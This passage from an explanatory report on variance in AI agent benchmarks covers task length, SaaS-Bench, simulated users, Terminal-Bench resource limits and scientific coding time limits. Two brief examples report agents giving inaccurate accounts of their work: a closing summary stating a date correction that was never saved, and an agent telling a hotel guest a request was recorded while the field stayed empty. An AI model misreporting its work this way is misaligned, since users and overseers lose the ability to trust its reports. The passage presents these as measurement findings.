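Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested the effect of length directly. They sorted 396 tasks into four bands by how long a person would need to complete them: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Each band has 33 tasks from each of three fields: software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open-weight models attempted every task three times at temperature 0.7 in each of two harnesses, one of which gave the agent a notepad. This produced 23,392 completed attempts.

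In the harness without the notepad, the average pass@1 was 76.3% in the shortest band, then 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% in the next three. Most of the drop came between the first two bands, and the longest tasks were no harder than those in the third band.

The time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how many steps an agent needs. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25. The models' average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks. The drop in pass@1 therefore reflects the kind of work as well as its length.

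Task length can also bias a score. In a preliminary run, three models on free accounts finished the short tasks but used up their daily quota before reaching the long ones, which inflated their apparent pass@1 by up to 15%. Khanal and colleagues switched to paid accounts and replaced two other models whose servers were never available.

They conclude that success decays faster than the independent-step model predicts, but applying their calculation to their full results shows slower decay for eight of the ten models. Their baseline assumes that a task in the third band has about four times as many steps as one in the first, so success should equal the short-task rate to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B scored 22.2%, below the predicted 33%, while Mistral Small 3.2 scored 62.6%, above the predicted 30% or so. The factor of four is a guess, but a larger one would lower the baseline. The slower decay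 in most models fits Ord's revised view better than the original one.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed acceleration to errors that are positively correlated across steps. But as the misreading example shows, correlation has the opposite effect when steps fail just as often as before. Their other evidence is that GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its attempts at short tasks before completing the first subtask, and 25% of its attempts at the longest tasks. This could equally be because the first part of a two-hour task is harder than the first part of a five-minute one.

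### A variance measure that follows the average

The study also introduces a Variance Amplification Factor, meant to show how much run-to-run variability increases on longer tasks. For each model, the factor is the variance of pass@1 across tasks in the two longer bands divided by the variance across tasks in the two shorter bands.

Variance across tasks includes differences in task difficulty. An agent that always solves the same 94 of 100 short tasks and the same 83 of 100 long ones would have results that never change between runs, but its variance across tasks would be 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.056 for the short tasks and 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.141 for the long ones. This gives an amplification factor of 2.5, about as high as that of any model in the study.

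The average pass rates alone nearly reproduce the published factors. The fourth column of the table is p(1 − p) for the longer tasks divided by p(1 − p) for the shorter ones, where p is the average pass rate.

| Model | Shorter tasks solved | Longer tasks solved | Ratio of p(1 − p) | Published factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.24 | 2.49 |
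| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Strong models start with success rates near 94%, where there is little room for variance, and fall towards 50%. Weak models start lower and fall towards zero. Khanal and colleagues noticed that the strongest models have the highest factors and call this a "capability signature". They advise choosing models that combine a high success rate on long tasks with a high factor. But if MiniMax M2.5 improved until it solved 93.9% of the longer tasks, as it already does with the short ones, its factor would fall to about 1, which would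 count against it under this advice.

Their theoretical argument has a related problem. They state that under independent errors the variance grows in proportion to eT(1 − e)^(T − 1), which peaks at T = 1/e. This is the probability that exactly one of T steps fails. It is a valid upper limit on the variance of a pass/fail outcome, p(1 − p), because the chance of any failure is at most eT, but it has a different shape. With e = 1%, it peaks at 0.37 at about 100 steps, while the variance peaks at 69 steps, where it reaches its maximum possible value of 0.25.

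Three attempts per task are enough to estimate the within-task variance in each band directly, as pass@1 minus pass^2. Khanal and colleagues define their main curve in terms of pass^k but plot pass@1.

### The same starting point, three different outcomes

On longer workflows, attempts can differ widely even when the pass/fail result is the same. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 106 tasks in 23 browser-based business applications, such as accounting and customer-management systems. Most tasks take more than 100 steps. Weighted checkpoints give partial credit, and a task counts as solved only if every checkpoint passes. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest partial credit, 43.9%, but solved only four of the 106 tasks (3.8%).

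Although the test system restores the applications to the same initial state before each attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points in three attempts at a workflow about a staff grievance. In the best attempt, it finished everything in two of the applications and failed only in the ticketing system.

Under strict scoring, all three attempts fail, so the task adds nothing to the variance. This corresponds to the 300-step end of the simple model, where pass/fail scores vary little between runs because almost every attempt fails. At a success rate of 3.8%, the standard deviation of a run's score on 106 tasks is at most 1.9 points. Ranking models by solved tasks still means little at this level, because chance could easily produce the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's four solved tasks and GPT-5.5's two.

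Shi and colleagues attribute the spread in partial credit to path dependence. As on SWE-bench Verified, attempts at the same task diverge within their first few tokens. A long workflow has many decisions where this divergence can affect the result, such as which application to open first, how to read an ambiguous field, and when to give up on a failed operation. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may not have enough steps left for the rest of the workflow.

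They also argue that the environment cannot be responsible, because every attempt starts from the same state. An identical starting state does not fully rule out the environment, since pages can still load at different speeds and all attempts run under a time limit. Still, slow pages are unlikely to explain a difference between 0 and 19 points.

### One customer record, ten lost points

Shi and colleagues trace one attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 in enough detail to show how an early choice affected the final result. The task was to record a client company, Arcturus Digital, with Elena Vasquez as its contact, and then enter invoices, a payment and other items for it in three applications.

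At step 246 the agent opened the accounting application's form for new customers. The form creates a company customer if only a company name is entered, and an individual if a first and last name are entered too. The agent filled in all three. At step 258 the display name menu listed only versions of "Elena Vasquez". The agent chose one, saved the record and noted that it had created the customer Arcturus Digital.

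It then attached two invoices, a payment and an accounting entry to this record. At step 311 it opened a balance report, which listed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000, and concluded that the accounting work was complete. The grader searched for a customer named Arcturus Digital and found none, so the checks for the customer, invoices, payment and balance all failed. The customer record was worth 1 of 33 points, but the run lost 10 points because of the mistake and finished with a score of 8.

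A single attempt cannot show whether Claude Opus 4.6 created the wrong kind of customer by bad luck. Two other models made the same mistake, so the form probably misleads agents fairly often. Repeated attempts would show how often Claude Opus 4.6 makes this mistake, and therefore how much it adds to the spread.

Checkpoints in a long task are not independent. Shi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of long tasks with a calculation that assumes they are: if each of 12 checkpoints passes with probability 0.95, all of them pass 54% of the time. Similarly, if five independent checkpoints each pass 80% of the time, all five pass in 33% of attempts, and the number that pass has a standard deviation of 0.9. If the five instead pass or fail together because they depend on one record that is right 80% of the time, all five pass in 80% of attempts and the standard deviation is 2. Dependence between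 checkpoints therefore makes full success more likely than multiplying their pass rates suggests, and makes partial scores noisier.

In another task, the same model detected at step 124 that a bill was dated 19 March instead of 20 March, and opened the bill to correct it. It never checked whether the correction had been saved, and its closing summary gave the right date although the database still held the wrong one. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three attempts at this task.

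### Simulated customers as a source of chance

In office tasks that involve a conversation, the other person's replies also vary. Yao and colleagues deliberately built this variation into τ-bench. They set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1.0, and wrote the database tools to return the same result for the same call on the same data. So apart from the small server effects that remain at temperature 0, the differences between GPT-4o's attempts began with the customer's wording.

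A simulated customer can also make a sound agent fail. If the customer's instructions don't mention a preferred payment method, the customer may name a different one in each attempt, and the final database will differ from the one the grader expects. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each retail task and inspected the tasks with low success rates. They still missed some, and 4 of the 40 failures they later examined by hand came from typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions.

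Thinkingbox, a larger successor, also uses a simulated user and checks the final database. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. An agent can tell the guest that it has added the request while the booking field is still empty, and a grader that reads only the conversation might pass the agent.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes the full benchmark, in which 18 models attempt each of 507 tasks 20 times. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, banking IT and consulting support. GPT-5.4-mini plays the user at temperature 0.3. The opening request is always the same, but the user's later replies depend on what the agent asks.

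Li and colleagues checked how closely the simulated user follows its instructions. Two language models examined 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% as containing an unsupported claim or a contradiction. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they sampled, so the true rate is probably nearer 3%. The flagged share was 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B and 23.9% in those with GPT-5.2. Every agent faces the same simulated user, but some evidently prompt many more doubtful replies, which could shift their average scores as well as add noise.

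No one yet knows how much of the run-to-run variance comes from the user. In 39% of the 15,000 conversations sampled for the audit, the user said nothing after the fixed opening request, so any variation in those conversations must have come from something else.

### Twenty attempts at each of 507 tasks

GPT-5.4 solved 65.36% of the Thinkingbox tasks on an average attempt. Microsoft reports that it solved 128 of the 507 tasks (25.25%) in all 20 attempts and never solved 45. If all tasks were equally hard, it would solve only 0.6536^20 of them, or about 0.02%, in all 20 attempts, which is 0.1 tasks. Even an agent that solved every task 90% of the time would solve only about 62 of them in all 20 attempts. As with GPT-4o on τ-bench, the successes must be concentrated in tasks that the model solves almost every time.

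Five of the models show that the average success rate is a poor predictor of this concentration. The last column gives the estimated run-to-run standard deviation in percentage points. For an average score s, the total variance is s(1 − s). Li and colleagues' standard errors give the variance between tasks, and the remainder is the variance within tasks.

| Model | pass@1 | Solved 20 of 20 | Mixed results | Solved 0 of 20 | Standard deviation |
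|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 0.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 | 1.6 |

If the tasks were all equally hard, all five standard deviations would be between 2.1 and 2.2 points. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it solved in every run, and nearly five times as many that it failed in every run. A company that can check results and try again would eventually solve more of these tasks with Kimi-K3. GPT-6 Astra is the better choice when each customer gets one attempt and the company can restrict the agent to the kinds of task it handles reliably.

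Claude Opus 5 scores 1.1 points higher than GPT-5.4. With only one run each, GPT-5.4 would have come out ahead about a quarter of the time. Over 20 runs, the difference is about three times its standard deviation, so Claude Opus 5 is very likely better on these particular tasks. Li and colleagues treat the two as equal because their error bars also account for the choice of tasks, which makes them much wider, at 1.9 and 1.6 points.

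An agent that solves a task in all 20 attempts may still fail it later. An agent with an 86% success rate on a task has about a 5% chance of solving it 20 times in a row, and one with a 14% success rate has the same chance of failing all 20 times. Some of the tasks in the outer columns would therefore give mixed results with more attempts.

The published pass^20 values are not all calculated the same way. For GPT-5.4, Li and colleagues report 30.62%, higher than Microsoft's 25.25%, because they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs then counts as 0.36 instead of 0. They accept this bias because the method still separates models on difficult tasks. Their figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, is the share of tasks it solved every time, so it is not comparable with their GPT-5.4 figure. The counts in the table avoid this problem.

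Task length explains little of the difficulty in this benchmark. Retail tasks need 4.4 actions on average and insurance tasks 4.7, but across 14 models the average success rate was 58.8% on retail and 33.2% on insurance. Travel tasks need 8.8 actions, the most of any group, but the models solved 39.6% of them.

Twenty repeats can also show when a difference is not due to chance. Microsoft lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 37.91%, while Li and colleagues list it at 32.09%, both averaged over 20 attempts at 507 tasks. For this model, such an average should have a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, so the setup or the scoring must have differed between the two results.

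## Terminal-Bench: memory limits and crashed containers

The amount of memory and processing power each attempt gets can change an agent's score. Anthropic measured this effect on Terminal-Bench, where agents use a command line and often have to compile programs, train models or install large software packages.

### A task and its container

According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), a Terminal-Bench task consists of a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. The container is an isolated environment with its own files and installed programs, and it usually shares a physical machine with other containers. Version 2.0 of the benchmark, from November 2025, has 89 tasks.

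The agent runs commands in the container and reads the output until it finishes or runs out of time. The tests then check the final state of the container and, according to Snorkel AI, don't check the commands that led to it. The agent can therefore use any method that fits within the available memory and time.

One task, bn-fit-modify, concerns a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which influence which. BenchFlow's guide to this kind of work, *bn-fit-modify*, covers recovering the arrows from data, estimating the probabilities, forcing a variable to a certain value, and drawing new samples from the changed network.

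### Guaranteed memory and the hard limit

Each task specifies an amount of memory, such as 4 gigabytes. The system can treat this number as a guaranteed allocation, which it reserves for the container, or as a hard limit, above which it starts killing programs. Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, has options for using the number either way or both, according to its manual, *Managing Resources*.

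Setting the guaranteed memory and the memory limit to the same value leaves no headroom. Suppose an agent's program normally needs 3 gigabytes but takes 4.2 for a second while it compiles some code. With both settings at 4 gigabytes, the system can kill the program even if the machine has plenty of free memory. With 4 gigabytes guaranteed and a limit of 12, the program keeps running through the same spike.

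Anthropic ran its tests on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, with the two settings equal. This is easy to do by accident because, according to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, if a user sets only a limit, Kubernetes by default copies it into the guaranteed allocation.

Chance also affects whether a container survives. Kubernetes kills programs for exceeding the memory limit only when the operating system detects a shortage, so the same spike may end one attempt and not another. Kubernetes can also evict a container that exceeds its guaranteed allocation if other containers use up the machine's memory. A generous limit therefore protects an attempt from its own spikes but can leave it dependent on what else is running. If a container demands too much processor time, the system only slows it down, but this can still push an attempt past its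 time limit.

### Six setups with the same agent

Anthropic began its study because its scores did not match the official leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing from container errors. The leaderboard used a different hosting service, which let containers briefly exceed their allocation. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, harness and tasks in six setups, ranging from strict enforcement of each task's specification to no cap. It counted infrastructure errors, which are failures caused by the test machinery rather than the agent's choices.

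| Hard limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict setup |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the specification | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | about 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the setups were equally good. Tripling the limit clearly reduced the errors (p < 0.001) but had no detectable effect on the score.

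Preventing a crash raises the score only if the agent then solves the task. Anthropic found that most attempts that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, because the agent was not on its way to a correct solution when it ran out of memory.

The scores are too imprecise to confirm this. Tripling the limit removed errors from 3.7% of attempts, so a gain of 2 points would mean about half of those attempts then succeeded. If the p-value comes from an ordinary comparison of the two setups, a difference of 2 points with p = 0.40 has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The data would then fit anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Anthropic's explanation therefore depends on what it saw in the individual attempts.

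When the cap was removed instead of being set at three times the specification, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6% of attempts, but the score rose by almost 4 points. Even if all of the attempts that no longer hit errors succeeded, more than 2 points must have come from attempts that had not counted as infrastructure errors before.

One possible explanation is how Kubernetes enforces limits. When a container runs out of memory, the operating system typically kills one program inside it, and the container can keep running. The agent then sees an installation fail, tries a worse approach and submits a wrong answer, so the run looks like an ordinary failure. Extra processing power may also have helped slow programs finish in time.

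### Memory and the choice of strategy

Anthropic attributes the later gains to approaches that work only with ample resources, such as installing large packages or running tests that use a lot of memory. On bn-fit-modify, some models start by installing pandas, networkx, scikit-learn and their dependencies. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent writes any code for the task. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

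A tight memory limit can lower an agent's success rate and also make its results less consistent. Suppose an agent installs the large packages in 60% of its attempts and uses the lean method in the other 40%, and that either method works 90% of the time when there is enough memory. With generous limits, the agent succeeds in 90% of attempts, and the within-task variance is 0.09. If the limit rules out the large packages, the success rate falls to 36% and the variance rises to 0.23, because the outcome now depends mostly on which method the agent picks. An agent that always installs the large packages would fail every time under that limit, so its variance would be zero.

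Memory matters less on software repair. Anthropic also varied the memory available for 227 SWE-bench problems, with 10 attempts at each. The score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline. If results on each problem varied between attempts about as much as in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so a gap of 1.54 points is suggestive but not conclusive. The scores rose with each increase in memory, which makes a real effect more likely.

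### When a fixed shift becomes variance

The 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench is a systematic difference between two setups, so averaging over repeated runs does not remove it. The same effect becomes run-to-run variance if conditions change between runs. A busy machine may have less memory available, and a slow model server leaves the agent time for fewer steps. Anthropic observed anecdotally that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because traffic affects how quickly the model responds, but did not measure the size of the effect.

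How much repetition helps then depends on when the runs take place. Let σ be the run-to-run standard deviation under constant conditions, and d the standard deviation of the shifts that changing conditions cause. The variance of the average of R runs is

(σ² + d²) / R if conditions vary independently from run to run, and

σ² / R + d² if all the runs share the same conditions.

If, for example, σ = 3.5 points and d = 2 points, the average of five runs on different days has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 points for five runs in a single evening. The evening's scores would also look more consistent, even though their average is less accurate. This supports Anthropic's advice to run benchmarks at several times of day and on several days.

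Time limits are more likely than crashed containers to cause such drift, at least on the official leaderboard. The GitHub user simonw (2026), in *Terminal Bench 2.0*, counted how 10,947 attempts by 27 combinations of model and harness ended. The time limit stopped 1,596 of them (14.6%), while only 31 (0.3%) had an error from Daytona, the service that hosted the containers. However, the count cannot show how many agents ran out of time because of a slow server, or how many carried on after a program was killed for exceeding a memory limit.

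Many of these timeouts would not add to the variance anyway. On make-doom-for-mips, which asks for a version of the game Doom that runs on MIPS processors, 109 of 123 attempts timed out and none succeeded. Server speed matters more on tasks such as db-wal-recovery, where 48 attempts timed out and 27 succeeded.

### Gaps under three points

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points until they know the setups match. It gives this advice because scores varied by almost 2 points across moderate resource settings, on top of 1 to 2 points of ordinary statistical uncertainty.

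Claude Opus 4.6's results support the warning. TechInformed reports that the model scored 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Anthropic's own tests and 62.9% in an entry on the public leaderboard. A reader who saw the same 2.5-point gap between two different models might well conclude that one was better.

But the statistical uncertainty on Terminal-Bench is larger than Anthropic's figure. For an agent that solves 65% of tasks, the simple formula that treats all tasks as equally hard gives a 95% margin of error of ±4.4 points with five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, and ±9.9 points with one. The formula overstates the uncertainty for a fixed list of tasks, but the margins on the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard are still ±2.0 to ±2.9 points. If two agents each have a margin of ±2.5 points, the difference between them has a margin of ±3.5. A 3-point gap can therefore be due to chance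 even when the setups match exactly.

Even when two models are tested with the same setup, the gap between their scores may also change under a different setup. Anthropic repeated its experiment on several of its own models and found that extra resources helped all of them, but by different amounts. The reference page *Terminal-Bench 2.0* gives scores for two models before and after faulty tasks were repaired and time limits were extended to four hours. Claude Mythos Preview rose from 82% to 92.1%, and GPT-5.4 from 68.3% to 75.3%, so the gap between them grew by about 3 points.

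It is reasonable to doubt a gap of less than three points, but a larger gap is not necessarily reliable. In Anthropic's experiment, the difference in resources alone changed the score by six points between the extremes.

### Repairs from version 2.1 to version 4.0

Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May 2026, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Eight had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Nine depended on something on the internet that had changed since version 2.0 was released, so two runs of version 2.0 a few months apart could have involved different tasks. Others had instructions that did not match their tests.

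The repairs changed the scores more than the ranking. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on the two versions and found score increases of up to 12 points. The rank correlation between the versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. Even with a correlation this high, neighbouring agents can swap places, which matters when comparing two agents only a few points apart.

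Version 3.0, from July 2026, replaced the tasks with 74 harder ones. Version 4.0 followed in August and used Anthropic's method to set the tasks' resources. The Terminal-Bench team first ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose a lower setting that did not affect the final scores. The team also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

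This calibration method works only if the test runs are precise enough. Anthropic recommends choosing a guaranteed allocation and a hard limit whose scores are "within noise of each other", but this condition is easier to meet with fewer attempts. With a standard error of 2.4 points, as in the estimate above, a comparison would miss a true loss of 3 points about three times out of four. It would be better to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and run enough attempts to rule out anything bigger.

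The maintainers also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the removed tasks had become too easy, two triggered refusals, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. A task counted as too easy if all the latest models solved it in all five attempts. Removing such tasks makes room for harder ones, but it slightly increases the run-to-run standard deviation because the same unstable tasks make up a larger share of the benchmark.

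A reviewer for Terminal-Bench looked for unreliable tasks by running the reference solutions and tests in parallel and back to back. This exposed failures that a single clean run would have missed. Each reference solution is fixed, so if its result changes between runs, the agent cannot be the cause.

Most of the errors that remain in version 4.0 are refusals and responses that exceed the model's output limit. Strong models generally finish in time, but Claude Sonnet 5 was the main exception. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and its running time varied widely, sometimes reaching even the eight-hour limit. A setting that allows longer responses might have prevented some of Sonnet 5's other errors, but Terminal-Bench had not switched it on.

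The version numbers now indicate which old results are still valid. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* sets out the rule:

- A change in the first number means that the agent's environment has changed, so agents must repeat the affected tasks.
- A change in the second number means that the tests have changed, so saved results need new grades.
- A change in the third number leaves existing results valid.

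Regrading is possible because, since version 3.0, the agent and the tests have used separate containers, and the system saves the files the agent produced. Version 4.1 kept the 66 tasks of version 4.0 and updated the tests. When the same saved attempts get a different score under version 4.1, the difference comes from the grading.

### Five attempts at each of 66 tasks

The version 4.0 leaderboard is based on five attempts at each of 66 tasks, and all of its scores correspond to a whole number of successes out of 330. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 64.8% ± 3.1, and the margins for the 23 models ranged from ±2.4 to ±3.8 points.

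The Terminal-Bench leaderboard describes these margins as reflecting run-to-run variance, and their size is consistent with a 95% interval for this fixed list of tasks. If v is the average within-task variance, the margin is 1.96 times the square root of v/330. For Claude Opus 5.5, this gives v = 0.083, so a single run over the 66 tasks would have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Across the leaderboard, this standard deviation ranges from 2.7 to 4.3 points.

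This standard deviation is two to three times the 1.5 points typical of SWE-bench Verified, mostly because Terminal-Bench has so few tasks. If SWE-bench Verified had 66 tasks instead of 500, and they were just as unstable, its standard deviation would be about 4.1 points.

Claude Sonnet 5 seems less consistent than its score alone would suggest. It and Grok 4.5 both solved 12.4% of the tasks, but its margin is ±3.1 points and Grok 4.5's is ±2.6, which corresponds to about 40% more within-task variance for Claude Sonnet 5. The timeouts and overlong responses may be the cause, but each model had only 41 successes, so the difference could also be due to chance.

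Claude Sonnet 5.5 came second with 61.8% ± 2.9, 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The margin for the difference is ±4.2 points, so five attempts per task are not enough to tell which model is better on these 66 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's score has a margin of nearly ±10 points as an estimate for similar tasks in general, and more attempts at the same tasks would hardly reduce it.

The same problem affects newer models. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, then Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. These scores match 133, 129 and 127 successes out of 198, which suggests three attempts per task. If the three models are about as consistent as Claude Opus 5.5, the difference between any two of them has a margin of error of nearly ±6 points, so another set of runs could easily change their order.

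## Scientific coding tasks: time limits that decide whether an agent finishes

Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours per task, so strong models rarely run out of time. Under a much shorter limit, an attempt only slightly slower than usual can end without a result. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for each of four scientific tasks and measured how often the same agent finished.

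Each task involves a specialist model, a neural network that other researchers trained for one scientific purpose. The agent has to find the right model, prepare the data and write the code to run it. Wiedmann and colleagues varied five settings:

- Information: the task description alone, or with the name of the specialist model, instructions for loading it, or a full recipe.
- Reasoning: none, reasoning that the harness discards after each step, or reasoning that it keeps.
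- Verification: four levels of instruction, from no request to check the answer to an order not to submit without convincing evidence.
- Time: 5, 10 or 20 minutes.
- Model: three sizes of Qwen3.5, with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters.

This gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. With five attempts at each, there were 2,160 attempts per task and 8,640 in total.

### Predicting how RNA folds

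A strand of RNA folds back on itself, and some of its bases pair up. In the RNA-folding task, the agent has to predict these pairs for 300 sequences. It writes each answer as brackets and dots. In ((...)), for example, the first base pairs with the last, the second pairs with the second-to-last, and the middle three stay unpaired.

The agent works in an isolated environment with a GPU and four specialist models, two for astronomy and two for genomics. Each comes with a short file that names the model and links to its paper and code. The right model for this task is RiNALMo, which predicts contacts between pairs of bases. These predictions can conflict, for example by pairing one base with two others, so the agent also needs a procedure that turns them into a valid structure. It saves the structures in a file and submits them by calling the "finish" tool.

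The grader compares the predicted pairs with the known ones and calculates an F1 score, which is high only if most of the predicted pairs are correct and most of the real pairs are among them. RiNALMo scored 0.735 when Wiedmann and colleagues ran it themselves, and the language model alone scored 0. They report an agent's result as the share of this gap that it closes:

gap closed = (agent's score − language model's score) / (specialist's score − language model's score)

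Finished attempts scored 0.628 on average, which closes 85% of the gap. An attempt that runs out of time gets no score.

The agent made about 45 tool calls per attempt, about five of which returned errors. It successfully ran at least one command with RiNALMo in 99% of attempts but finished only 62%. So in most of the attempts that timed out, the agent had found the right model and probably spent its time getting the model to work or converting its output.

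### How often the agent finished

The other three tasks are answering 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts) among 613 sequences, and estimating the redshift of 20 galaxies from images. Redshift is how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light.

| Task | Attempts that finished | Configurations that always finished | Sometimes | Never | Average time per attempt |
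|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy questions | 95.3% | 81.9% | 18.1% | 0% | 3.1 min |
| Promoters | 89.3% | 63.7% | 36.1% | 0.2% | 4.6 min |
| Redshift | 76.3% | 54.6% | 40.3% | 5.1% | 5.7 min |
| RNA folding | 61.7% | 21.3% | 72.0% | 6.7% | 7.9 min |

The tasks that took longest had the lowest completion rates. The average times understate how long the work would have taken, because the time limit cut off the slowest attempts.

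Across the four tasks, 42% of configurations finished in some attempts but not in others. More attempts could only have raised this share. Based on the formula for mixed results from the SWE-bench experiment, two attempts with the same configuration had different outcomes 17–22% of the time on average, and 29–38% of the time on RNA folding.

If every configuration had the same 61.7% chance of finishing the RNA task, about 90% of configurations would have finished in some runs but not others. The actual share was 72%, so some configurations finish more reliably than others. But by the same formula, 61–81% of the variance in finishing was between repeated runs of the same configuration.

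The instability also varies widely between tasks. Wiedmann and colleagues later added two medical tasks with a smaller set of configurations, and only 14% and 8% of those configurations had mixed results. The 42% therefore describes the original four tasks under these limits and should not be taken as typical of scientific coding.

### Close to the limit

A time limit affects variance most when an agent typically needs about as much time as it has. Suppose, for example, that an agent has 10 minutes and that about two thirds of its attempts take between 1/1.34 and 1.34 times its median finishing time.

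The factor of 1.34 comes from *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), which measured the typical spread in cost between identical attempts at coding tasks. Two other experiments found a similar spread in token use. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), the highest input-token count among ten attempts was typically about 2.5 times the lowest, and in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the highest of four was about twice the lowest. A factor of 1.34 would give ratios of about 2.5 for ten attempts and 1.8 for four.

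The table assumes that the logarithm of the finishing time follows a bell curve.

| Median time needed | Finishes within 10 minutes | Finishes if everything takes 10% longer | Chance that five attempts have mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 98% | 4% |
| 9.5 minutes | 57% | 44% | 93% |
| 20 minutes | 1% | 0.4% | 4% |

The agent in the middle row needs 9.9 minutes on average, just under the limit, and still fails to finish 43% of the time. A 10% slowdown lowers its completion rate by 13 percentage points but lowers that of the agent with ample time to spare by only about one point, even though both agents might write equally good code.

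A longer time limit can make results noisier. If the limit rises to 20 minutes, the agent in the middle row finishes about 99% of the time, but the agent in the last row goes from almost never finishing to finishing half the time, so its results vary much more from run to run even though it does better.

The number of tokens an agent produces is an imperfect guide to how long it takes. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an attempt's wall-clock time as all the time from start to end, including model responses, tool use and any waiting for a free machine. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a Qwen model in the OpenCode harness produced 24.6% fewer tokens than the same model answering directly, but took 49.6% longer.

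In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment, running tools took 55–70% of the time with the three Qwen models, and generating text took the rest. If the server took 20% longer to generate text, an attempt would take 6–9% longer overall. That could determine whether an attempt close to the limit finishes, but most of the variation in finishing times probably came from what the agent did, such as how many steps it took and how much code it ran.

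Other attempts running on the same machine can also leave an agent less time for its task. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where parallel containers share a network connection, so downloads take longer when more attempts run at once.

### Five, ten and twenty minutes

More time raised the completion rate for all three model sizes, but it did not always raise the scores of finished attempts. When the limit increased from 5 to 20 minutes, the average share of the gap closed fell by 0.067 for the smallest model and by 0.030 for the middle one, but rose by 0.025 for the largest.

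Part of the drop is a selection effect. A longer limit lets slow and struggling attempts submit an answer, so their poor scores now count toward the average. To separate this effect from a real decline, Wiedmann and colleagues compared only configurations that had finished attempts under all three limits. The drop for the smallest model shrank to 0.045, and disappeared when they required at least three finished attempts under each limit.

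The smallest model may well be more useful with 20 minutes than with 5. An unfinished attempt closes none of the gap, so if the model's finished attempts close about 80% of it, a relative increase of about 10% in the completion rate would cancel out the fall of 0.067.

The redshift estimation task shows when extra time helped. The scores below are R² values. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 matches predicting the average redshift for every galaxy, and negative scores are worse than that.

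| Information given | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
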